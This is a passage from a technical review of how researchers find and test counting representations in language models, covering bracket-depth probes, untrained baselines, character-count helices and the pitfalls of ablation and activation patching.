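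For each layer, a linear probe was trained to predict nesting depth on 4,000 tokens and tested on 1,000 others. Training accuracy was at least 99%, but the best test accuracy across layers was 53.8% for Gemma-2-2B, 52.5% for Gemma-2-9B and 57.3% for Qwen3-4B. The same method predicted Python indentation with about 94% accuracy on test tokens in all three models, so the method can work. Indentation, a confound for depth in real code, was therefore much easier to read from these models than depth.

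Bassi and Tomar suggest that the probes learned which bracket tokens tended to occur at which depths in the training data, associations that did not hold on the test tokens. The size of the probe probably contributed too. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear classifier can usually fit arbitrary yes/no labels on up to about twice as many points as it has inputs, provided that the points are in general position. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 coordinates, so a near-perfect fit to 4,000 training tokens would be unsurprising even if the labels were random.

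The test accuracy is well above the 9% expected from guessing among eleven equally common depths, but a probe that recognised only depth 0 and otherwise guessed the most common depth could also easily beat 9%. Bassi and Tomar averaged Gemma-2-2B's residual stream after layer 8 at each depth and compared the directions of the averages. Depth 0 had a distinct direction, while the directions for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, which suggests that the actual probe may be doing something similar.

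In the middle and later layers of all three models, a single direction captured more than 90% of the variation among the averages. The averages may lie along a line in order of depth, or the direction may mostly separate tokens outside all brackets from tokens inside. A single direction would capture all of the variation even if ten of the eleven averages were identical and one was far away. The nearly identical averages fit the second explanation better, but they don't prove it, because a large component shared by all the averages can hide small differences between depths.

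The evidence from the learned features is similarly mixed. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature was active at depth 0, one rose with depth and one peaked at the greatest depth. The rising feature suggests that the model represents more than the difference between inside and outside, although it could also be tracking the number of openers. The depth-0 feature was also among the top features for other quantities, where it mostly marked a value of zero. Bassi and Tomar describe it and three similar features as markers for the beginning of a structure, so "depth 0" would be too narrow a label.

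They also replaced three directions of the residual stream with values from a token at another depth. The probe's accuracy fell by 0.26 to 0.42, while replacing random directions changed it by at most 0.004. The probe therefore relies on these three directions, but they may encode token identity rather than depth. The test also doesn't show whether the model's own predictions would change.

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth is "locally computable from token identity", so attention heads don't have to construct it. This can't be true of depth in general. In `a = [[1], [2]]`, the same token `]` occurs at depths 1, 1 and 0. Token identity predicts depth only to the extent that the two are correlated in a dataset, and a flaw in this dataset may have strengthened the correlation. The artificial sequences always closed with `)`, whatever the opening bracket was, so any `]` or `}` came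 from real code, where depths were probably distributed differently. The study is better evidence about how probes fail than about how these models represent depth.

### What an untrained model already contains

Probes can predict some quantities from a transformer's activations before training. Ji and colleagues fitted probes to the residual stream of Pythia-1B at 154 points in training, beginning with its random initial weights. On strings with two types of bracket, a probe at layer 2 of the untrained model predicted depth with an $R^2$ of 0.864. For the distance back to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, the $R^2$ was 0.034 before training, 0.558 after 2,000 steps and 0.684 at the end.

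The likely reason is that depth is a sum. Untrained attention heads produce nearly even averages, and a probe can approximate depth from these by weighting openers positively and closers negatively. The distance to the unmatched opener, however, depends on token order. For example, `[ [ ] x` and `[ ] [ x` contain the same tokens, so an even average can't distinguish them. Both end at depth 1, but the unmatched opener is three tokens back in the first and one token back in the second.

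The trained model may still use depth, and Ji and colleagues used interventions to identify a bracket circuit in it. But while the rise from 0.034 to 0.684 is evidence that training made the opener's distance readable, a high probe score for depth isn't evidence that training produced the depth information.

The same problem occurs outside language. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compares a network trained to generate molecules with an untrained copy. Linear probes on the untrained network's embeddings came within 0.036 of the trained network's score on every property tested, and within 0.005 on drug-likeness. Automated labels don't solve the problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features learned from randomly initialised Pythia models can also receive labels that look meaningful.

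Sometimes the untrained copy does much worse. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for features in individual dimensions of three recent language models. The search found 11 of 175 target features in an untrained Mistral 7B and none in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B. The scores that remained above chance came from similarities between token embeddings, which exist even when the weights are random. An untrained baseline therefore doesn't account for every finding, and researchers have to measure its score for each quantity.

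### Three baselines for every claim

The confounds and the results on untrained models lead to three comparisons that any claim about a counting neuron needs.

A baseline that uses only token identity predicts that each token in a new file has the depth most common for that token in the training files. In `a = [[1], [2]]`, always guessing a single depth is right for at most 4 of the 11 tokens. Guessing from the token is right for 9, missing only one of the three `]` tokens and one of the two `␣[` tokens. This example overstates the baseline's accuracy because it uses the same line for fitting and testing. For a neuron, the equivalent is how much of its variance the current token explains.

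A baseline that uses position alone predicts the most common depth at each position. *Refit the Probe* reports that this baseline is right 24.2% of the time on artificial strings with eleven possible depths, compared with 9.1% for guessing among equally common depths. In a control that swapped whole label sequences between strings, which preserves the usual rise of depth with position, probes also reached 24%. Probes with the real labels reached 100%.

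A common alternative is to train the control probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. The difference is called selectivity. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) reports selectivities from 48.8% to 85.8% for probes of bracket depth in the hidden states of transformers trained on such strings. High selectivity shows that the probe isn't just memorising its training data. However, the probe could still be reading position or token identity instead of depth, because random labels are unrelated to those as well.

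One control is to repeat the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights, using the same files and scores. The comparison should be between the best neurons in each model, since neurons with the same index in the two models don't correspond. Using several random copies shows how much the best score varies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists versions that take less compute or are more specific, such as randomising a single block, using a partly trained model or applying a random rotation to the activations. Rotation is especially relevant to neurons because if random directions in an MLP's activations track depth as well as its best neuron does, there is nothing special about that neuron.

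The three baselines can be combined in a single number. Fit one model that predicts the neuron's activation from the current token and position, then another that also has the depth, and compare them on new files:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2(\text{token, position, depth}) - R^2(\text{token, position}).$$

Suppose the token and position explain 60% of the variance in a neuron's activation, and adding depth raises this to 75%, so the neuron's $\Delta R^2$ is 0.15. If the best neuron in an untrained copy reaches 0.12, most of the 0.15 could come from averaging by random attention heads. If the best untrained neuron reaches only 0.01, training probably produced the neuron's link with depth, or with some other quantity the comparison left out, such as the number of openers.

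## Counts spread over many neurons

A model can track a quantity well even if no single neuron passes these comparisons. If a dozen neurons each respond to a different part of the range, the quantity explains little of any one neuron's activity, and only the whole group identifies the value. The fullest account of such a case is Gurnee and colleagues' October 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last newline. Its evidence concerns learned features, a subspace and attention heads, not MLP neurons. A 2026 study of an open model matched similar features to individual neurons.

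### Ten features for 150 counts

Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped prose to line widths of 15 to 150 characters and found that ten of the 10 million learned features in their dictionary followed the character count, each over its own range. The ranges got wider as the count increased, and for most counts, two of the ten features were active.

Two overlapping features can identify a count that neither can identify alone. Suppose one is active from 35 to 55 characters and the other from 45 to 65, and that both rise and fall in straight lines:

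| Character count | Feature that peaks at 45 | Feature that peaks at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 52 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 58 | 0 | 0.7 |

An activation of 0.7 in the first feature could mean a count of 42 or 48, and the second feature's activation distinguishes between them. Neuroscientists call this a population code. Place cells in a mouse's brain work similarly, each active when the animal is in a particular spot. In a single-neuron code, one neuron's activation would instead rise steadily with the count.

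A sparse dictionary can cut a smooth curve into pieces, so the ten peaks don't prove that the model itself has ten separate units. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe two ways learned features can represent a curve. A few features can span the whole space that contains the curve and all be active together, or many features can each cover one stretch of the curve. In practice they found a mixture, with some stretches split too finely and others covered several times. They argue that this is one reason dictionaries trained from different random starting points disagree. The character-count features seem more consistent, since Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes.

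### A curve that a linear probe can read

The researchers first looked for the count with one-dimensional regression probes, which reached an $R^2$ of 0.985 after layer 1. This fit is too imprecise to show that the model stores the count along a single direction. If all counts from 1 to 150 are equally common, the typical error is still about 5 characters, slightly more than the length of an average token, and whether the next word fits on the line of text can depend on one character.

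A linear probe can read a count from a curve if the curve rises with the count along one direction. On a spiral staircase, for example, a person's height predicts how many steps they have climbed. Haiku's curve of averages has 95% of its variance in six dimensions and looks like a helix in the first three. The ten features alone reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

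### Why one dimension is not enough

If counts are represented along a straight line and noise requires neighbouring counts to be at least one unit apart, the vector for 150 has to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Gurnee and colleagues point out that such a large range is a problem for a transformer, and that normalisation makes it worse.

Normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size, leaving mostly its direction. Suppose the rest of the stream contributes 50 units at right angles to the line that encodes the count. At count $c$, the combined vector's angle from the rest of the stream is then $\arctan(c/50)$. Going from 0 to 1 turns the vector by 1.1 degrees, but going from 149 to 150 turns it by only 0.12 degrees. All points on the line fit within half a turn, however long the line is, and the largest counts crowd together.

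A curve can keep all the vectors the same length and still separate the counts. Here is a made-up one in six dimensions:

$$v(c) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\,(\cos\theta c,\ \sin\theta c,\ \cos 2\theta c,\ \sin 2\theta c,\ \cos 3\theta c,\ \sin 3\theta c), \qquad \theta = 1.8^\circ .$$

Every vector has length 1, and neighbouring counts are 0.068 apart along the whole curve. With only the first two coordinates, rescaled to length 1, they would be 0.031 apart. The faster waves in the other four coordinates more than double that distance.

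These waves have a side effect. The dot product of two counts that are $d$ characters apart is

$$v(c)\cdot v(c+d) = \tfrac13\,(\cos\theta d + \cos 2\theta d + \cos 3\theta d),$$

which is 1 at $d = 0$, 0.78 at 10, 0 at 25 and −0.44 at 40, but rises again to about 0 at 67. Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rebound, which they call ringing, in the averages, the probes and the feature directions in Haiku. They also show mathematically that it appears when an arrangement in which only nearby counts are similar has to fit into a few dimensions.

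The curve also makes it easy for an MLP neuron to prefer one count. Give a neuron the input vector $v(50)$ and a constant of −0.5:

$$a(c) = \max\big(0,\ v(50)\cdot v(c) - 0.5\big).$$

This neuron is active from 35 to 65 characters, peaks at 50 and is silent everywhere else, because the ringing never gets near the threshold. With the count on a straight line, a single neuron of this type could produce only a ramp. A layer that reads a curved count could therefore easily contain a whole row of peaked neurons. (A curve has another advantage, which is that attention heads can rotate it to compare the count with the line width.)

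### How attention heads build the count

Gurnee and colleagues traced the counting in Haiku to attention heads in the first two layers. These heads use the token embeddings, which contain each token's length in characters.

Each head in the first layer produces a rough estimate. The previous newline acts as an attention sink, so for the first few tokens of a line the head attends only to the newline. After that, it spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. Let $s$ be the number of tokens for which the head stays on the newline and $r$ the largest number over which it spreads its attention. Tokens average about 4 characters, so the head's output points to roughly

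$$4s \ \text{ characters if it attends only to the newline}, \qquad 4(s+r) \ \text{ if it no longer attends to it}.$$

One head attends to the newline for about 4 tokens and then to at most about the previous 8 tokens. Full attention to the newline therefore means about 16 characters, and no attention to it means about 48 or more. The head then raises this estimate if the tokens it attends to are long and lowers it if they are short.

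A single head can do little more than tell the start of a line of text from the rest, but other heads switch at different distances. The output of each head in the first layer lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears when the outputs are added. For example, if one head's output grows early in the line of text and another's grows late, the sum first moves in the first head's direction and then turns towards the second's. The heads in the second layer also read the first layer's estimate and sharpen it. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93 from the summed outputs of five heads in the first layer, and with 0.97 from eleven heads across both layers.

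The attention heads mostly estimate the number of tokens since the newline, multiply it by an average token length and make a correction. This is more approximate than the running total that "counting" suggests. The MLPs therefore have no obvious role in adding up the characters, although the study doesn't rule out that they refine the result.

Some of the counting heads attend to the string `@@` in the output of git, a program that tracks changes to code, where it can mark a new place to start counting. On this account, inserting `@@` into ordinary wrapped prose should disturb the count, and it did disrupt the prediction of a newline. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. The most disruptive strings were mainly code symbols and delimiters, and strings that drew more of the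 heads' attention away tended to have larger effects.

### Replacing one count with another

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count directly, in the prompt where the line has reached 42 of its 50 characters and the next word is "aluminum". If $\mu_c$ is the average activation over all tokens with count $c$, they replaced the activation $a$ with

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c .$$

This replaces only the average for the token's count and keeps whatever is particular to the token. They made the change at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, setting the count at the earlier token 6 characters lower to keep the counts consistent. The word, its full stop and the space take up ten characters, so they fit only if the count is 40 or less.

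Substituting the count changed whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough. This is stronger evidence than a probe score because it shows that the model's prediction depends on this subspace. However, the experiment doesn't quite isolate character count. Tokens with a high character count also tend to have many tokens between them and the newline, so swapping the averages changes both.

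### The same curve in open models

Outside researchers can't examine Haiku's weights, so the open models are an important check. In February 2026, T-Tech fitted linear probes for the character count to the residual stream of seven models, using web text wrapped at 150 characters:

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Probe $R^2$ | Variance of the averages in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
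| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The stronger models had the same kind of smooth curve as Haiku, and learned features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B peaked at positions spread over almost the entire line. But the count was easiest to read somewhat later in the network than in Haiku, and three dimensions captured nearly as much of the variance as six did in Haiku. Haiku may have a sharper count, which would need a more strongly curved path. The difference could also come from the text, since T-Tech used one line width and Gurnee and colleagues used many.

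GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, predicted 19.7% of the newlines correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%, so size alone doesn't explain which models learn to count characters. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more. The Gemma-3 models predicted 64% to 75% of newlines correctly, even though the linear probe had a low $R^2$ in the one that T-Tech examined. A low $R^2$ is therefore not good evidence that a model lacks the count.

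T-Tech's measurements are correlational, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Their best probe was also at layer 5, with an $R^2$ of 0.86 on counts from 20 to 150, and three dimensions again captured almost all the variance of the averages. Setting these dimensions to zero in text wrapped at 150 characters raised the model's average error in placing the newline from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

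Todd and colleagues also trained three probes whose outputs together trace an ideal helix. Removing the three directions of these probes, by contrast, did little harm at widths up to 150. This may be because a probe's direction is chosen for prediction and needn't be where most of the signal is. Suppose one coordinate contains the count plus some noise, $c + n$, and another contains only the noise, $n$. The best probe subtracts the second from the first and recovers $c$ exactly. Removing the probe's direction still leaves the sum of the two, $c + 2n$, which contains the count. Averaging over many tokens removes the noise, so the averages vary only along the first coordinate, and removing that coordinate eliminates the count.

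The name "helix" can also mislead. In both studies of Llama-3.1-8B, the curve would take about 155 characters to complete a full turn, which is close to the 150 characters over which the researchers measured it. Principal component analysis, which picks out the dimensions, can turn any smooth path into waves that fit the sampled range. Todd and colleagues found that an ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in its three dimensions for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when they extended the range to 300. The curve doesn't begin a second turn, so the model probably has no 155-character cycle. Repeating the analysis with text wrapped at 100 and 200 characters would show whether the period changes with the range.

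They then trained a small set of added weights to move the model's averages onto the ideal helix, without training on the newlines. Over widths up to 300, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the text. But training a single probe direction to give the right count reduced the error to 7.9, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the helix. Copying just the improved helix coordinates into the original model only reduced the error to 12.9, so the training must also have improved something outside those three dimensions.

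Models also represent counts along curves in other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues found such curves in Haiku for the row and column numbers of Markdown tables. Dunefsky and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct random strings of 5 to 49 characters. The query vectors of three attention heads traced a curve as the position in the string changed, and the corresponding key vectors traced a similar curve as the target length changed, with the same ringing between them.

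### From features back to neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that MLP neurons can form a population code for the character count. Transcoders are sparse dictionaries trained to approximate what an MLP layer computes. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, the paper reports eight transcoder features with clean peaks at particular character counts. The tuning curves of seven closely matched those of single MLP neurons. For most of the seven, the input and output directions matched too, so these features largely reproduced individual neurons. In one case the curves had similar shapes but the weights didn't match, so a matching tuning curve alone isn't enough to identify a feature with a neuron.

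The match doesn't extend to the ten features in Haiku. Those features are active from the first layers on, whereas in Gemma 3 4B close matches between features and neurons are rare in early layers and become common only about halfway through the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared tuning curves and weights but didn't test whether these particular neurons affect where the model breaks a line.

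Single neurons can also follow a number closely without belonging to such a row. Wu and colleagues used prompts that name a number, so the model doesn't have to count. The correlation between the best neuron's activation and its prediction on held-out data ranged from 0.68 to 0.98 across the 17 models. Both rising and peaked neurons occurred. In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, many peaked neurons had similar tuning curves for "17" and "seventeen", so they responded to more than the digits. A search for a running quantity should therefore allow for both kinds of code in the same model.

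### Finding and describing the family

The search starts with the same tuning curves as before, but the goal is now a set of neurons that together cover the range of counts. It helps to rank neurons by how much their mean activation varies with the count, then sort the top ones by the count at which they peak. In that order, a population code appears as a diagonal band of overlapping curves with no large gaps. Gated neurons need separate curves for positive and negative activations, because averaging over both signs could cancel out two real peaks. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the two signs act like separate features, and one of the neurons they matched to a character-count feature matches it through its negative activations.

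Neurons that belong together should also be active at related times, even in unlabelled text. Neighbours in the row will often be active together, while neurons with distant peaks almost never will. Bhalla and colleagues use this pattern to group learned features by fitting a statistical model to which features are on at the same token. In artificial data, the groups matched the curves the researchers had built in. They also found that comparing only the features' directions can miss such groups. The same method should work for neurons once their activations are converted to on or off using a threshold.

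The label should describe the whole family. "Active at 45 to 65 characters" is accurate for one member but doesn't describe what the set does. A better label, with invented numbers, would be "nine neurons in layer 20 that together cover 5 to 140 characters since the newline, with ranges that widen from 15 to 50 characters, and that predict the count on new files to within 6 characters". The prediction error has to come from a probe on all nine neurons. Interventions should also act on the set. Removing one neuron leaves its neighbours to cover most of its range, so a small effect wouldn't show that the family is unimportant. Bhalla and colleagues add that changing one feature by itself can push the activations off the curve, to a point that corresponds to no count. In a different task, Arora and colleagues found that small groups of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B represented the state that a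 city belongs to, and that steering these groups changed which state capital the model named.

The neurons in a family will probably respond to other things too. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in Gemma 3 4B, a neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as those of a transcoder feature, but its weaker activations were clearly less so. In one layer, a typical feature was active only about a third as often as the neuron it was matched to. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several meanings and no neuron dedicated to red. Naganna and colleagues note from earlier work that arithmetic neurons can also contribute to more than one calculation rule. A neuron that peaks at 50 characters in wrapped prose may respond to something unrelated in a chat or a poem, so its entry in the family's label should list what else activates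 it on ordinary text.

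## Testing whether the model uses what a neuron encodes

Even if a neuron or a family of neurons tracks a count closely, later layers may not use its output, or other neurons may cancel it. To test whether the model uses the count, researchers have to change the activation and measure the effect on the model's predictions. Ablation is the weakest version of this test because it can show only that the predictions depend on the neuron in some way. Replacing the activation for one count with the activation for another is stronger because researchers can check whether the prediction changes to match the new count.

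### What each kind of ablation leaves behind

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, and for a neuron that tracks a count, almost any value corresponds to some count. For example, neuron A from the invented label has mean activations of 0, 1.0, 2.5, 3.6 and 4.1 at nesting depths 0 to 4. Suppose 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of tokens are at those depths, respectively.

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to 0 at every token. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Neuron A's activation is 0 at depth 0, so ablating it gives later layers the signal for a token outside all brackets. A neuron that peaks at depth 3 may normally have an activation of 0 at most other depths, in which case the ablation changes its activation only on tokens at depths near 3.

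Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a set of texts. For neuron A the average is 1.24, which is close to its activation at depth 1, so the ablation gives every token a typical count rather than removing the count. The activation hardly changes at depth 1 but falls by 2.86 at depth 4. If most test tokens are at typical depths, the average damage can be small even when the model relies heavily on the neuron, so it is better to report the damage separately for each depth.

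*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes the mean separately for each token position, which can preserve even more information. A neuron that tracks the number of tokens so far has nearly the same activation at position 100 in every text, so this mean ablation barely changes its activation.

Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation from another text, chosen at random. The neuron then has only values that occur naturally, but with the depths above, more than a quarter of the replacements would come from a token at the same depth. Two less common methods also tend to insert a typical count. Optimal ablation uses the constant that least harms the model's predictions. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), which isn't about MLP neurons, tried replacing activations with the most common one. For neuron A, that would be the value for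 depth 0.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a single scale. Take two prompts that differ only in the quantity of interest. If the neuron's activation is $a$ on the prompt being tested and $a'$ on its partner, replacing $a$ with $v$ has a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'} .$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, −1 gives it the partner's activation, and 0 puts it halfway between. For neuron A and a pair of prompts at depths 2 and 1, the doses are:

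| Ablation | Value | Dose on the depth-2 prompt | Dose on the depth-1 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.33 | 2.33 |
| Mean | 1.24 | −0.68 | 0.68 |

On the depth-2 prompt, zero ablation moves the neuron's activation well past its depth-1 value. On the depth-1 prompt, it moves the activation further from the depth-2 value, which could make the model more confident in the right answer. An average over both prompts would mix these opposite effects.

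Ahmad and colleagues tested four open models on judging whether statements were true or false, not on counting. In each model, swapping the activations of one or two MLP neurons removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the preference for the right verdict. A single neuron can therefore have a large effect, at least on a yes/no judgement.

### Replacing one count with another

Patching in another count avoids having to choose a neutral value. The experiment subtracts the neuron's mean activation at the current count $c$ and adds its mean at another count $c'$. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap for Haiku's character count. If the model uses the neuron to read the count, its output should shift toward what it would produce at count $c'$.

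Researchers should write down the expected output before running the experiment, and do so for several values of $c'$. Suppose that a nested list has reached its last item at depth 2, and that the model's score for `]]` is 1.0 higher than its score for `]`. If the model uses the depth, patching in depth 0 or 1 should make this difference negative, while depth 3 or 4 should leave it positive. Here are made-up results for three neurons:

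| What the model uses the neuron for | Depth 0 patched in | Depth 1 | Depth 2 (no change) | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | −1.3 | −1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Being inside any bracket | −1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Something unrelated, which any change disrupts | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Patching in only depth 0 couldn't distinguish the first two neurons. The third neuron would look important in an ablation test, but its effect doesn't depend on which depth replaces the original.

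When many neurons contribute to the choice, patching one may shift the scores without changing which ending scores highest. Researchers can then predict the direction and order of the shifts instead. As controls, patching in an activation from another text with the same count should have little effect, and any patch should have little effect on predictions unrelated to brackets. The texts that supply the activations also need to be checked for confounds, because if deeper tokens come later in the file, the patch changes position along with depth.

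### Ending a sentence early

Dunefsky and colleagues' study of counting down is the best example of this kind of test in a large model, although they patched the whole residual stream at chosen tokens rather than individual neurons. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, the model's sentences were almost always exactly the right length. At 24 words, the median error was still under four words.

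The experiment used pairs of prompts with the same final word but different target lengths. For example, one prompt might ask for 10 words and the other for 7, both ending in "telescope", and the model's two sentences might begin with the same six words. The researchers would cut the longer sentence off after those six words and patch in the residual stream from the 7-word prompt, either at the number or at the `-word` token after it. If the model now treats the target length as 7, the next word should be "telescope".

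Patching the `-word` token from about layer 4 to layer 18 sharply raised the score for the final word, making the model more likely to end the sentence at the shorter length. After layer 18, patching had almost no effect. Apparently, the length information reaches the `-word` token at around layer 4 and has been passed to later tokens by the end of layer 18. A probe might still find the length in the `-word` token after that, but changing it there would have little effect on the output.

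In that task the prompt gives the length as a number. In a second experiment the model had to work out the length itself, which is closer to tracking a running quantity. The prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, each ending in a backtick, followed by a third string. At the two closing backticks, the researchers replaced all the activations with those from a prompt whose strings had between 10 and 24 characters. They predicted that the model would then expect the third string to end at the shorter length. They took the expected end to be the first point where a backtick became the most likely next token.

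With the patch, the model's output matched the shorter length almost as closely as when the model read the shorter string normally. The experiment used 15 shorter lengths and 3 longer ones, with five repetitions of each combination, so it is much stronger evidence than one successful swap. It shows that the closing backticks hold a length the model uses, but not whether that length is in characters or tokens, since shorter strings have fewer of both. To show that an MLP neuron holds the length, researchers would have to repeat the experiment while changing only that neuron's activation.

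### What survives when a probe's direction is gone

Many studies combine a probe with ablation. They train a probe to read the count, remove the direction it uses from the residual stream and measure how much worse the model does. *Refit the Probe* shows that this usually fails to remove the count. For a unit vector $\hat w$ along the probe's direction, the ablation is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot \hat w)\,\hat w .$$

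If the ablation removed the count, a new probe trained on $h'$ would do badly. In a four-layer transformer trained on bracket strings, the probe for nesting depth had an accuracy of 1.000 before the ablation, and a new probe reached 1.000 after it. In a Mamba model, which is recurrent and has no attention, the accuracy for parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even) went from 0.987 to 0.988. *Refit the Probe* reports such a recovery in every case tested, even when the ablation removed all the directions that the original probe used.

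A two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model stores a value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read $y$ perfectly. The model fails if later layers also read the first coordinate, but performs as well as before if they read the second. The value is still present in both cases, so the size of the performance drop doesn't show whether the model needs it.

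Researchers can run the same check on a neuron by ablating it and then training a new probe on the residual stream that leaves its layer. If the probe still recovers the nesting depth, the ablation hasn't tested whether the model needs the depth. The probe must be trained on the same vector that the ablation changes. These vectors can differ at the last layer of Pythia models, where a common software option returns the residual stream after normalisation, while an ablation changes it before normalisation.

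To remove a count more thoroughly, the study trained a probe, removed its direction, trained another on what was left and continued until no linear probe beat chance or a limit was reached. It then deleted all the collected directions while the model was running. The loss is relative to the accuracy that the model had above chance,

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{ablated accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}},$$

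and the control deletes the same number of random directions:

| Model and quantity | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Relative loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer transformer, depth | 32 of 128 | not given | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Four-layer transformer, depth | 100 of 128 | 0.314 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Fine-tuned Pythia-160M, parity | up to 256 of 768 | 0.538 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
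| Fine-tuned Pythia-160M, depth | 256 of 768 | 0.420 | 0.918 | 0.418 |

The parity result for Pythia-160M is good evidence that the model needs the subspace, since deleting random directions did almost no harm. Removing the single best direction had lowered relative accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. But the 0.713 is an average over four fine-tuned copies with a standard deviation of 0.35, so its exact value is unreliable. The evidence for depth in Pythia-160M is weaker because deleting random directions was also harmful, and because much of the depth information remained after the deletion. The new probe's accuracy was 0.420, far above the chance level of 0.09.

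Removing the information a linear probe can read doesn't always affect the model's performance. In one small Mamba model, deleting 23 directions brought a new parity probe down to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, and the model still did the task perfectly well. It may have used parity in a form that a linear probe can't read, or computed it again in some other way.

A high probe score also doesn't show where an intervention will matter most. For bracket depth in Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most harm at layer 7, with a relative loss of 30% compared with 19% at layer 11. In the larger Pythia-410M, the probe was most accurate at layer 22, and removing its direction did the most harm at layer 9. Testing only the layer with the best probe could therefore miss most of the effect on depth. The exact layers are uncertain because results varied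 widely between copies. For parity in Pythia-160M, both peaks were at layer 11.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Patching a direction can produce the opposite error, in which the model's answer changes as predicted even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It has three hidden units:

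$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

The network uses only $h_3$. $h_1$ follows the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. If we patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, $h_1 + h_2$ changes from 1 to 5 and $h_1 - h_2$ stays at 1, so the hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for input 5, so the patch appears to have found where the network stores its input.

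The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should predict "Mary". Makelov and colleagues searched the activations of all 3,072 neurons in one MLP layer for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching the direction they found removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name.

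The layer's output has 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on it. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions reduced the effect to 13.5%. Patching all the neurons in the layer together slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The layer therefore contributed little in normal use, and the patch had activated a pathway that is normally inactive. For a direction in the residual stream, the corresponding three effects were all between 120% and 141%, as expected if the model uses the direction.

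In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. The patch in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also show that the test can reject a direction that is clearly correct. In the tiny network, patching $h_3$ alone changes the output from 1 to 5, but only to 1.8 after they subtract the part that has no effect on the output.

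That figure depends on not rescaling the direction after the subtraction. With rescaling, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction also gives 5, so the test can't tell the two apart in a network this small. In a larger model, patching the whole layer is a useful additional check.

A single MLP neuron usually affects its layer's output, so patching it can't fail in quite this way. But two neurons may track nesting depth equally well and have opposite output vectors. Their effects then cancel, so patching only one changes the output even though the pair normally contributes nothing.

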